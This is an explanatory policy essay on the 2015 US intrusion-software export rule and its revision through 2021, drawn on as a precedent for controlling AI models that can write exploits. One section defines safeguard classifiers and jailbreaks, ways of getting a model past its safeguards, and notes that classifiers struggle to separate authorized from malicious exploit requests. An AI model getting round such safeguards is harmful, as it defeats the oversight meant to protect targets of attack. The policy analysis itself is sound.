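# Lessons from the 2015 intrusion software dispute for controlling cyber-capable AI

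## What was the 2015 dispute about?

The intrusion software dispute was over an export rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015. The rule would have required companies and researchers to get a government licence before sending certain hacking tools, or the knowledge needed to build them, abroad. It was aimed at commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments for breaking into people's phones and computers. Security researchers, technology companies and members of Congress objected that the rule also covered the tools and conversations that researchers and companies use to find and fix software flaws. The department dropped the draft after ten weeks and did not adopt a revised rule until 2021.

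Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Some AI models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and in June 2026 the US government restricted two such models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The 2015 dispute is the nearest precedent for a government trying to keep hacking capability from spreading without depriving defenders of the tools they need.

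### How an export control works

An export control is a legal duty to get permission before sending certain things abroad. Wolf (2016), then the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that their purpose was an "enforceable regulatory net" over particular goods, software, technology and services going to particular destinations, uses and users.

A control list describes each item in technical language in its own entry. If an item fits an entry, the exporter may need a licence, which officials can grant or refuse. A licence exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. Most encryption products, for example, qualify for an exception. A rule that removes the exceptions therefore restricts exports much more than its list entry alone would suggest.

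Software and technical knowledge can be exported without a physical shipment. Emailing controlled source code to another country is an export. US law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). If an engineer in California explains a controlled technique to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India.

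Much of the list that the United States uses comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement founded in 1996. It had 41 member states in 2015 and has 42 now. The members keep one list for munitions and another for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and they change both lists by consensus. Each state then writes the changes into its own law, with a great deal of discretion (Korzak, 2025, *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*). The arrangement covers only the transfer of listed items, not their development, possession or use. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) counted at least 22 non-member states that also apply the dual-use list. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, drafts the rules that put the changes into national law.

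### How defenders find and repair flaws

In 2014 researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found a mistake in OpenSSL, a free software library that a large part of the web used to encrypt its traffic. Anyone could send an affected server a short message, falsely claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The mistake, nicknamed Heartbleed, was a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break security. A program that sends the false message and collects the reply is an exploit.

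The people who found the flaw told the OpenSSL developers privately, and the public learned of it when the developers released a fix, a process called coordinated disclosure. A company that wanted to know whether its own servers were still vulnerable could then commission a penetration test, in which someone attacks the servers with the company's permission. The tester's exploit may be the same few lines of code as a criminal's, since the two differ in whether the company gave permission, which can't be determined from the code.

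Security research is also international. In Google's public objection to the 2015 rule, Martin and Willis (2015) wrote that the company had paid more than $4 million in rewards to researchers from over 30 countries. They named Heartbleed among the bugs that such research had uncovered.

### From Bahrain to Vienna

Spyware uses many of the same techniques on people who have not agreed to it. In April and May 2012, pro-democracy activists in Bahrain received emails with attachments that looked like pictures and documents about arrests and meetings. One batch used the name of a real Al Jazeera correspondent. Opening an attachment installed a program that took screenshots, logged keystrokes, recorded Skype calls and collected passwords, then sent the results to an internet address belonging to Bahrain's main telecommunications company. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto,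 analysed the emails and the program in *From Bahrain With Love* (2012). In the memory of infected machines, the researchers found the name "finspy", a product that the British company Gamma International marketed to governments. They said they suspected the program was this product and invited Gamma to explain. Two years later somebody leaked the product's internal files, and The Intercept (2014) reported that the files included logs from its Bahraini administrators.

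In October 2012, Citizen Lab (2012) also linked a tool from the Milan firm Hacking Team to attacks on Mamfakinch, a Moroccan citizen-journalist group, and on Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. The trade newsletter WTTL (2013) reported that the original proposal for new controls came from European governments that had discovered that European firms supplied Libya's Muammar Gadhafi with equipment to secretly monitor the internet.

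Wassenaar's members accepted two proposals at their meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2013. France proposed controlling systems that search and map the traffic of a whole network. Britain proposed controlling "offensive cyber tools", by which it meant malware that governments use to take over a device, according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. The French item was narrow and caused little trouble afterwards. The British item introduced the term "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a device's protections to take or change data or to alter how a program runs. The item controlled the means of making, operating and delivering such software.

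Privacy International had campaigned for export controls on spyware for two years, yet it warned within days that the British item's definition was too broad and could catch more products than its drafters intended. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the group reported that officials involved in the drafting had told it they never meant to catch legitimate research tools. In July 2014, three computer scientists went further. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items" Put Security...* that the definition described elementary operations of software engineering, present in nearly any innovative program.

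Collin Anderson, a researcher in Washington, read the control more narrowly. After studying spyware vendors' brochures and manuals, he concluded in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* that it covered a small set of products whose only purpose was surveillance. He considered Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing program, to be outside the control because the list exempts software that is generally available to the public. But he also advised authorities against any broad reading that would regulate exploits or the trade in vulnerabilities. Even his favorable interpretation therefore depended on how national regulators would apply the text.

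### The proposal of May 2015

BIS published its proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. It did not have to consult the public first, since the law exempts rules that involve military and foreign affairs. Van Diepen (2016), for the State Department, told Congress that Wassenaar changes usually go straight into a final rule. This time BIS invited comments until 20 July and admitted that it did not know what the impact would be. It asked, among other things, how many deemed-export licences a company would need and whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research".

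Under the US version of the rule, exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost no licence exceptions would apply, apart from certain exports to or on behalf of the US government. The rule would also affect defenders. BIS wrote that the new entries included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and that the controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

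BIS promised to look favourably on exports to US companies and their subsidiaries in most countries, to certain foreign business partners, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case, with human rights among the considerations, and it expected to issue broad licences to make up for the lost exceptions. However, it would presume refusal for any product with "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities, and it did not define either term. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that has no fix yet.

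### Who objected, and why

The docket closed with 264 comments, which the House Oversight Committee described as overwhelmingly opposed.

Google's comment on the proposal was among the bluntest. Martin and Willis called the proposal "dangerously broad and vague" and expected the company to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because the controls could cover emails, bug-tracking systems, instant messages and even some conversations in person. BIS had estimated that each application would take 58 minutes. At that rate, ten thousand applications would take one person nearly five years of full-time work. The delay is arguably a bigger problem than the paperwork, because a flaw stays open while its finder waits for an answer. Google wanted a standing exception for anyone reporting a flaw to the manufacturer. During the comment period, BIS had tried to calm the argument by publishing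 answers that said information about a vulnerability and its causes would remain uncontrolled. Google thought that, under the draft, such information would still sometimes need a licence.

Other companies objected that their security work crossed borders. The trade paper Defense Daily reported that Cisco's Eric Wenger called it "unrealistic" to expect everything needed to secure a complex network to sit in one country. Symantec's Cheri McGuire warned that its American researchers might need a licence for more than a cursory conversation with colleagues overseas about a new flaw. Lemos (2015), in *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, quoted her alongside Mark Kuhr of Synack, a security firm that worked with researchers in 35 countries. Kuhr argued that the rule would make Synack's business untenable. McGuire's example is an ordinary export, since the colleague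 is abroad. The deemed-export rule would have added foreign colleagues in the same office, and the two restrictions together would have left an international security team with few people it could talk to freely.

Human Rights Watch's criticism is harder to discount than the companies' forecasts, because companies have an interest in light regulation. Human Rights Watch, Access, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, New America's Open Technology Institute and Anderson himself told BIS that the rule was overbroad. These groups wanted an exception for mass-market security software, another for defensive use by non-government buyers, and a licensing policy focused on human rights. Four House members from both parties, Jim Langevin, Michael McCaul, David Schweikert and Ted Lieu, also wrote that they sympathised with the aim but feared that the lack of relief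 from deemed-export licensing would slow the disclosure of vulnerabilities and so weaken American security.

Nate Cardozo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought that BIS had also misjudged its target. In Threatpost's *Unusual Re-Do of US Wassenaar Rules Applauded*, he said that Hacking Team and FinFisher, the maker of FinSpy, owned a few zero-day exploits but relied mainly on old exploits and on tricking people. The Bahraini emails support his point, because they worked by getting recipients to open a disguised program. The Mansoor case is less clear, since Citizen Lab examined the possibility that the attackers had used a vulnerability linked to the French company VUPEN. Still, if Cardozo was broadly right, the harshest clause in the draft would have missed much of what the spyware firms did while restricting testers, who, as the four representatives observed, use such capabilities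 to see how a network copes with a previously unseen attack.

The rule never took effect, so how much harm it would have done is uncertain. The predicted licence counts and warnings of delay came from people who wanted the rule changed, and BIS might have issued its broad licences quickly. The complaint about scope is better supported, because BIS itself included penetration-testing products and vulnerability research in the text.

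On 29 July, nine days after the deadline, a department spokesman told Reuters that a second version would follow and that "the first one will be withdrawn", as The Washington Times (2015) reported the next day. Deputy Secretary Bruce Andrews indicated that the public would get another chance to comment, according to *Commerce to rewrite anti-hacking export rules* (Bennett, 2015).

In early 2016 the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the control itself, and by December 2017 the Wassenaar members had added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to cyber incidents. The United States adopted the amended control in its regulations in 2021.

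### From spyware to AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers offer their models in two main ways. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on their own machines, beyond the developer's control. With hosted access, the model stays on computers run by the developer or a partner, and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor use and cut people off. A developer can also add a safeguard classifier to a hosted model. This is a separate system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should withhold. A classifier has much the same difficulty with requests for working exploits as BIS had with penetration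 tests, because a request may read the same whether or not the target's owner has agreed.

The 2015 dispute suggests three lessons for restricting cyber-capable AI models, and each needs testing against what has happened with AI. The first is about overbreadth. A rule may cover much conduct that its authors did not mean to restrict, as a rule against spyware covered penetration tests. The second is about harm to defenders, the people who find, test, report or repair flaws with permission, because they apply for licences and wait while attackers can ignore the rule. The third is about definitional drift, a change in what a controlled term covers, which can come from reinterpretation, reuse in another rule or a change in the surrounding technology. British officials had malware in mind when they proposed their control in 2013, but a year and a half later BIS read the agreed words as covering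 proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

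## Why did a rule aimed at spyware catch ordinary security work, and how was it repaired?

BIS copied the definition of intrusion software in its draft rule from the Wassenaar list (Federal Register, 2015). Some of the draft's reach therefore came from wording that 41 states had agreed on, and some came from how BIS used that wording. Objectors in 2015 often failed to distinguish the two, so several of their complaints were fair to only one of them.

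### The definition, clause by clause

A program counted as intrusion software if it met two conditions. The first was that it had been "specially designed" or modified either to "avoid detection" by "monitoring tools" or to "defeat" a device's "protective countermeasures". According to the notes to the definition, monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and systems that detect intruders on a network. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, and the notes give three examples. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions out of memory set aside for data. Address space layout randomisation puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to find them. Sandboxing runs a program in a sealed-off area where it can do little damage.

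The second condition concerned what the program did on the device, and a program could meet it in either of two ways. Clause (a) covered "the extraction of data or information", or the modification of data. Clause (b) covered making a program run somebody else's commands, which it defined as "the modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" to allow "the execution of externally provided instructions".

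FinSpy fits the definition, but so does almost any useful exploit, because current operating systems have these countermeasures switched on and an exploit that can't get past them is of little use. The definition applies whether or not the device's owner has given permission.

The drafters explicitly excluded hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine), debuggers (which let programmers step through a running program), reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and software for tracking or recovering a company's devices. They had evidently noticed that legitimate software uses some of the same techniques as spyware. But the exclusions only narrowed the term "intrusion software", and nobody needed a licence to export intrusion software anyway.

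### What needed a licence

The negotiators defined intrusion software but left it off the control list. Separate entries instead covered equipment and software designed for "the generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law means technical knowledge. In the Bahraini case, the console an official used to assemble, send and control the program that copied an activist's passwords would have needed a licence, but the program itself would not.

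The British department responsible said this structure was meant to protect research, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). A control on the malware itself would have stopped researchers from sending each other samples, and anyone carrying an infected laptop across a border might have needed a licence.

Researchers were not reassured. Sergey Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the official account of how researchers communicate was factually wrong. Researchers exchange samples, but they also explain why an exploit works, what else it might work on and how to find more flaws of the same kind. Because that explanation is knowledge for developing intrusion software, a researcher could send a foreign manufacturer an exploit and still need a licence to explain it. Bratus thought the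 manufacturer would suffer most, since a company that doesn't understand the mechanism tends to write a patch that blocks the sample but leaves the underlying flaw open. He pointed to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities where a manufacturer had first rated a flaw as minor and later had to raise the rating, in some cases to critical, after further exchanges with the researcher.

Defenders also use software that generates, operates, delivers or communicates with exploits and malware. Bratus gave BIS a long list of such tools. Anderson (2015) listed more in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, a joint submission with five advocacy groups.

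| Tool | What defenders do with it | Listed function |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration-testing suites such as CANVAS and CORE Impact | Attack a client's systems with permission | Generation, delivery, communication |
| Malware sandboxes such as Cuckoo | Run captured malware in isolation and study it | Operation, communication |
| Automatic exploit generators | Prove that a flaw is exploitable and needs a fix | Generation |
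| Immunity Debugger | Analyse malware and write test exploits | Generation |
| Third-party updaters | Repair software that its maker no longer supports | Delivery |

The exclusions were too narrow. The definition exempted debuggers from being intrusion software, but a debugger made for writing exploits could still count as software for the *generation* of intrusion software, a category with no such exemption.

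Some of these examples are stronger than others. BIS accepted that the rule covered penetration-testing products, but said it knew of no other defensive products it covered and asked the public for examples. The malware sandbox is a good one, because its whole purpose is to run intrusion software and communicate with it. Updaters are a more doubtful example. BIS had answered that a program which updates itself does not "defeat" a countermeasure by interacting with it, and Bratus could only reply that outsiders who patch abandoned software sometimes have to break its protections.

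His case is weakest for the free tools he named, Metasploit, Nmap and Scapy, because US export rules don't apply to published software. They could have applied to a firm's unpublished additions to those tools. Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting and changing the behaviour of running programs, falls outside the definition, although Bratus and colleagues had argued in 2014 that it fits "squarely". It does what clause (b) describes, but it fails the first condition because Microsoft didn't design it to hide from antivirus software or defeat a countermeasure.

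### What the negotiators meant and what BIS added

Fair evidence suggests that the negotiators meant the rule to be narrow. General notes to the Wassenaar list exempt public-domain software and knowledge, basic scientific research, and software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the seller. Entries for knowledge usually cover the "development, production or use" of an item, but the one for intrusion software covered only development. British authorities, who had applied the new entries since the start of 2015, told Privacy International that reporting a vulnerability required no licence. They also interpreted the control as excluding zero-day exploits, programs for unlocking iPhones, and fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.

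BIS went further in several ways. Its best-known step was to count proprietary research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation as knowledge for developing intrusion software. It also proposed to withhold from the new items the licence exception through which the United States applies the Wassenaar note on mass-market software. This drew less notice at the time but was probably as important for companies. BIS reasoned that most of the new items contained encryption, which had its own rules, and so did not qualify for the exception anyway. Anderson and the five groups answered that some exploit-writing tools contain no encryption. They added that the United States would be imposing a restriction that the other members had not agreed to, on an industry whose spyware vendors were mostly foreign.

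Many penetration-testing products with encryption had been shipping under a separate exception for encryption products, which they would also have lost under the draft. Their makers would still have had to go through the encryption review, and would then have needed a licence as well. BIS expected to issue broad licences, but the draft did not include any.

The licence requirement for every destination except Canada also applied to transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the firm that made CORE Impact, gave Bratus an example. A US company has bought CANVAS, and its foreign subsidiary wants to know whether a newly announced flaw affects any of its 3,000 devices. Headquarters must either get a licence to send the tool or run the test remotely, which probably means lowering some of the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in. Even the remote test might need a licence, depending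 on what the exploit did after it succeeded. Arce had an obvious commercial interest, but BIS confirmed that there was no exception for transfers within a company.

Finally, BIS added the presumption that it would refuse products with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. Neither term appears in the Wassenaar entries. Applicants would have had to explain how their product precluded such functions and hand over the relevant source code if BIS asked. A penetration-testing suite can hardly preclude them because, as Anderson and the groups pointed out, researchers often announce a new vulnerability by releasing a module for such a suite. Bratus observed that antivirus products use rootkit techniques, and that "zero-day" only means new to somebody. BIS had already said in its published answers that it would presume a product with these features to be "offensive by design" and that it expected few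 applications for them. Those assumptions may have been true of spyware vendors, but they suggest that BIS had not thought much about penetration testers.

This widening is an example of definitional drift. The wording of the definition stayed the same from December 2013 on, but officials disagreed about what it covered, and their readings changed over time. British officials read it as leaving vulnerability research alone, while American officials said in May 2015 that it covered proprietary research. By June, BIS was drawing a new line, though nobody had amended the draft. Threatpost reported that Randy Wheeler, who directed the bureau's Information Technology Control Division, said on a conference call that "studying and testing a vulnerability" needed no licence, while the "development, testing, evaluating and productizing of an exploit" did. A company asking its lawyers in July 2015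 whether it could export its research would have found all of these readings, but only the American ones would have counted.

The lost exceptions and the refusal policy differ slightly from drift, since they mostly changed what happened to items the definition already covered. The withdrawal of the mass-market exception comes closer to drift, because the Wassenaar notes kept mass-market software off the list entirely.

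### Did the control cover exploits?

Privacy International had warned about the definition in 2013, but in 2015 it thought most of the alarm was mistaken. It said the controls did not restrict "research into, development, or sale of software exploits", and that BIS officials had told it the same.

The rule's text did not list intrusion software itself, and BIS repeated in its published answers that exploit samples, zero-day exploits and proofs of concept (short programs that show an attack works) needed no licence. Much of the press coverage got this wrong.

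The claim about research and development is harder to defend. The list had an entry covering knowledge for the "development" of intrusion software, and officials' assurances could not remove it. Privacy International conceded in the same article that exploits used in products like FinFisher "might fall under" that entry. After BIS published its answers on 12 June, the group added that knowledge "peculiarly responsible" for making a program meet the definition would need a licence unless an exception applied. In its formal submission, the group accepted that the draft's language might affect security research. Its confident reply therefore relied largely on what officials intended, and it had itself complained that the protections for research were not clearly written down.

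BIS did try to specify which information would need an export licence. According to its answers, which Bratus reproduced and annotated, exporters would not need a licence for information on how to look for a vulnerability, what caused it or how to test it by trying different inputs. They would need one for information required for "developing, testing, refining, and evaluating" intrusion software. BIS gave the example of technical data for an exploit that can "reliably and predictably" defeat countermeasures and extract information. Exporters would also need a licence for information on preparing an exploit for delivery.

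The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) thought that BIS had contradicted itself. Researchers could freely send a working proof of concept, but information on how to prepare an exploit for delivery was controlled, and it is hard to send the first without revealing some of the second. BIS's two answers are technically consistent because export law treats code and explanation as different items, but people who report flaws send both.

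Heartbleed shows how awkward the line was. When the flaw became public, it was unclear whether an attacker could use it to extract a server's private encryption keys. The internet company Cloudflare and others invited people to try, and researchers and companies together found more reliable ways of doing it. In BIS's terms, they were refining an exploit until it could reliably extract information. They were also finding out how bad the flaw was, which every server owner needed to know. Because this work was public, it would not have needed a licence. But Anderson and the groups, who gave the example, noted that the same kind of work often happens in private. Bratus made the related point that software makers put little urgency into flaws that existing countermeasures already block, so the research most useful to them, which BIS proposed to control, is on flaws that get past the countermeasures.

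The joint submission has, I would say, the best argument in the whole docket.

A broker who sells an exploit to a spyware firm delivers a working program and a document describing the vulnerability. A researcher who reports a flaw to Microsoft sends much the same material. Outsiders could compare the two after Hacking Team's emails leaked two weeks before the comment deadline. The groups found that the buyer and the contract differed but the information was substantially the same, so they asked BIS to restrict the entry on knowledge to government recipients and to military or police uses.

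They also thought it futile to leave the proof of concept uncontrolled while controlling the explanation, since a competent reader can work out the technique from the code. Bratus had said that working it out would take manufacturers time and that they might get it wrong. The two arguments conflict, but either was a problem for BIS. The control does little to hinder spyware firms if the technique is easy to recover, since they can buy the code, and it slows down the people writing the fix if the technique is hard to recover.

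Bratus raised his most fundamental objection in December, after the comment period. The drafters had wanted to describe what software does, leaving aside what people want it for. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*, argued that clause (b) fails at this because nobody can determine a program's "standard execution path" from its code. "Standard" can't mean what usually happens, since programs have rare but legitimate functions. It can only mean what the programmers intended, and computer science has no general method for recovering that. Attackers increasingly exploit features that work as designed, and the designers say only afterwards that they never intended that use. A patch also fits the clause's wording, because it changes a program's path in order to run instructions from outside.

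The objection is sound for clause (b), but it is less damaging to the definition as a whole, because clause (a) does not depend on a standard path and software must still meet the first condition. Bratus answered that the first condition excludes little, since every exploit of practical interest defeats some countermeasure, and people helping ransomware victims must break the ransomware's own protections. His answer holds for exploits, but not for ordinary patches or for Detours. He showed that the definition does not distinguish a defender's exploit from an attacker's, but not that it covers most of software engineering.

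He also showed that BIS had made a technical error. BIS had said that a program which "only leaves evidence of a successful security breach" would fall outside the definition. But a typical proof of concept for Windows leaves evidence by making the vulnerable program open the calculator. Clause (b) applies because the program was never supposed to do that and the instruction came from outside.

### The renegotiation

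BIS could have fixed its own additions alone, but changing the Wassenaar entries required the other members' agreement, so the United States went back to them. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the government would try to have the intrusion software controls removed, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. That December the American negotiators brought technical experts from the security community, but could not get the other 40 members to agree even to narrower language. Lawmakers from both parties urged the new administration to try again, and in December 2017 the members agreed on changes.

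The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out three significant changes. In one, the entries for equipment and software, which had covered the "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it, replaced both terms with "command and control". They still covered generation and delivery. A malware sandbox communicates with a captured sample but does not normally command it, so the new wording seems to exempt the clearest of Bratus's examples. It helps penetration-testing suites much less, because many of them do command the exploits they deliver.

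The second change was a note exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the entries on knowledge. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to the people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The third change exempted software limited to providing basic updates and upgrades. An opinion article in The Hill said the security industry could "breathe easier".

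None of these changes altered the definition of intrusion software, which still contains clause (b) and its reference to the standard execution path. The members worked around the problem by asking who receives the knowledge and for what purpose. The original drafters had tried to avoid that question, which the joint submission had told BIS to ask.

### The American rule of 2021

BIS published its new rule in October 2021 and dropped most of what it had added in 2015, including the presumption of refusal for rootkits and zero-day exploits and the sentence on proprietary research. It replaced the lost exceptions with a new one, License Exception ACE ("Authorized Cybersecurity Exports"). The rule was due to take effect in January 2022, but BIS postponed it to 7 March, as Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reported.

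ACE allows exports of the controlled items without a licence to most of the world. Its limits depend on the country and on whether the recipient is a government. The United States sorts countries of concern into groups. D:1 is for national security concerns and includes China and Russia. D:2 is for nuclear concerns, D:3 for chemical and biological concerns, D:4 for missile concerns, and D:5 for arms embargoes.

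| Recipient's country | Private recipient | Government recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries | No licence | No licence |
| D:2, D:3 or D:4 only | No licence | Licence |
| D:1 or D:5 | Licence, with exceptions | Licence |
| Embargoed (E:1 and E:2) | Licence | Licence |

The exceptions for private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries cover vulnerability disclosure, incident response and certain favoured users, namely subsidiaries of US companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civilian medical institutions. The governments of Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan get a few narrower exceptions, mainly so that their incident response teams and police can deal with attacks.

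Whatever the destination, an exporter may not use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The 2013 definition had no such test. American law now distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in by whether it is authorized, which is the real difference between them, although the exporter has to judge this in advance.

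The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state that exploits remain outside the new controls, even when a program is both an exploit and a tool for commanding other exploits, though separate munitions rules may still cover military ones. BIS also explained that a tester who runs software on a server in the United States against a client's systems abroad has not exported it, because the regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services. Many commercial penetration-testing products stay under the older encryption rules and keep the license exception that their vendors had feared losing.

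The repair left some defensive work under control. The exclusion for disclosure applies only when the recipient is responsible for a fix, so BIS confirmed that it does not cover routine sharing of controlled information for general research. It also does not let a company send attack tools to any private customer in China who wants to improve its security. In one BIS example, an American specialist may train a private partner's incident responders in a D:1 country without a licence, but needs one if a few local officials also attend. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE "highly fact-specific" and said this limited its use to a narrow subset of exports. That complaint seems reasonable for companies with customers in China, but it matters less for a researcher reporting a flaw, because the exclusion in the list already takes the report out of the control and the researcher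 does not need ACE.

### One disclosure under three texts

Suppose a researcher at a private security firm in Boston finds a flaw in a controller that a German company makes for power stations. The researcher writes an exploit that takes over the controller despite its countermeasures, and sends it to the manufacturer with a second file that explains the technique and how to make it work every time. Neither side wants to publish, because power companies may take years to install a fix. Before sending the files, the researcher talks through the explanation with a colleague in the Boston office, a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

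Under the 2013 Wassenaar text, the exploit can be sent abroad without a licence. The explanation is knowledge for developing intrusion software, so the entry, read literally, covers it. The general note on public-domain knowledge doesn't exempt it, because the document is secret. British officials would apparently have allowed the explanation as a vulnerability report. The conversation in Boston crosses no border, and American law determines whether it counts as an export.

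Under the 2015 BIS draft, the researcher could still send the exploit. But in its answer 24, which covered almost exactly this case of private disclosure to a foreign manufacturer, BIS warned that information accompanying the exploit might fall under the new entry. The researcher would have had to separate the passages in the second file about exploiting the flaw reliably, which were controlled, from those about the flaw and its causes. BIS promised to look favourably on foreign business partners in friendly countries, but only if they were bound by contract to the American company, and someone who reports a flaw unasked usually has no contract. The firm would also have needed a licence for the conversation with the colleague, since BIS had confirmed that there would be no exceptions for deemed exports.

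Under the 2021 rule, which includes the changes of 2017, the researcher can send both files. In its 2022 answers, BIS repeated question 24 and this time wrote that the accompanying information is "also not controlled" when the researcher shares it with the manufacturer to resolve the vulnerability. The conversation with the colleague is also allowed. If the colleague is helping to coordinate the fix, the conversation is part of the disclosure and falls under the exclusion. If the colleague is merely interested, the exclusion does not apply but ACE does, because its restriction on private recipients in D:1 countries does not extend to deemed exports. The answer would be different if the colleague were acting for the Chinese government, or if the researcher had reason to expect an unauthorised attack.

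Some odd results remain. If the merely interested colleague moves back to Beijing and the two have the same conversation by video, the firm needs a licence. If the flawed controller were in use in China, the researcher could explain the technique to the Chinese government's incident response team so that it could coordinate a repair, because the exclusion for disclosure covers knowledge regardless of who receives it. But the researcher would need a licence to send the team a controlled tool for launching the exploit, even if the team wanted it to check its own power stations.

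## What did the controls do where they were in force?

The United States never applied the 2013 text, but other Wassenaar members did, including Japan. Britain, then in the EU, applied it from the start of 2015. The European Commission (2019) reported that the EU did not adopt the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response until October 2018. European researchers therefore worked for almost four years under the wording that Bratus and others had criticized.

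This makes Europe a good test of the Wassenaar wording but a weaker test of the forecasts that companies sent to BIS in 2015, because those forecasts also covered restrictions that BIS had added, such as the loss of nearly all licence exceptions. Google could have been right about the American draft even if the controls caused little trouble in Europe during these years.

### Research that people held back

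Mobile Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers break into phones for prize money. HP's Zero Day Initiative sponsored the sister contest in Vancouver in March 2015 and was expected to sponsor Mobile Pwn2Own in Tokyo that November. The initiative bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the product's maker, so information about a working exploit could cross several borders in an afternoon.

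HP withdrew its sponsorship of the hacking contest. Jewel Timpe, HP's threat research manager, told Threatpost that the company's legal and compliance experts had found no clear, quick way to get licences for transfers like these. She called the decision "a business and legal risk decision". In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP likewise blamed the difficulty of getting licences in real time. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, first announced the withdrawal on a security mailing list. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

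This is the known case that can most firmly be blamed on the controls, since HP gave them as its reason and had no obvious motive to invent it. But HP did not say that Japan had refused it a licence. Canada also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Timpe and Ruiu both said that Canada's rules were much clearer than Japan's, which is why HP still planned to sponsor the next Vancouver contest. The same international text stopped HP only in Japan, so much of the blame belongs to the way Japan applied it.

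The size of the loss is less certain. Ruiu said the contest would go ahead without HP and began looking for other sponsors. Press reports put HP's legal bill for studying the controls at more than $1 million. Timpe would not confirm the figure, though Ruiu insisted it was "not a joke". Two years later the initiative, which Trend Micro had bought from HP, was running the contest in Tokyo again. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced more than $500,000 in prizes for an event on 1 and 2 November. The Wassenaar members agreed on their exemptions only in December, so the exemptions can't explain the return. Perhaps the lawyers had found a workable procedure by then, or the new owner was willing to take more risk.

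The Vancouver contest had gone ahead in March, but according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*, the organisers emailed prospective entrants to say that "exploits are export controlled items" and that they should consult a lawyer. The Wassenaar list did not control exploits themselves, but the advice may still have been sensible. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta (2025) see signs that some governments do use the control to regulate certain exploits and advanced penetration-testing tools.

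The other well-known case is a student's dissertation that was published with pages missing, and the controls were only part of the reason. Grant Willcox was studying ethical hacking at Northumbria University in England. To test EMET, a free Microsoft tool that made programs on Windows harder to attack, he wrote three exploits to get past it. One of them defeated all of its protections on a fully patched computer. He published the dissertation in the summer of 2015 without the pages describing the exploits.

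Two decisions lay behind the missing pages. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reported that the university's ethics board would not let Willcox publish the exploits, because it thought this "too risky" for the university if somebody used them to attack a company. Export controls did not affect that decision, since they do not cover published material. They did influence the second decision, which was not to share the exploits privately with researchers abroad. Willcox wrote that people in other countries knew EMET well and would have given him useful comments. He also thought that he needed more research to understand the tool fully and couldn't do it with a team that included foreigners. Threatpost reported that he would offer the code to security consultancies inside Britain instead. The lost collaboration seems to me a more serious harm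 than the missing pages, which the university would probably have removed anyway.

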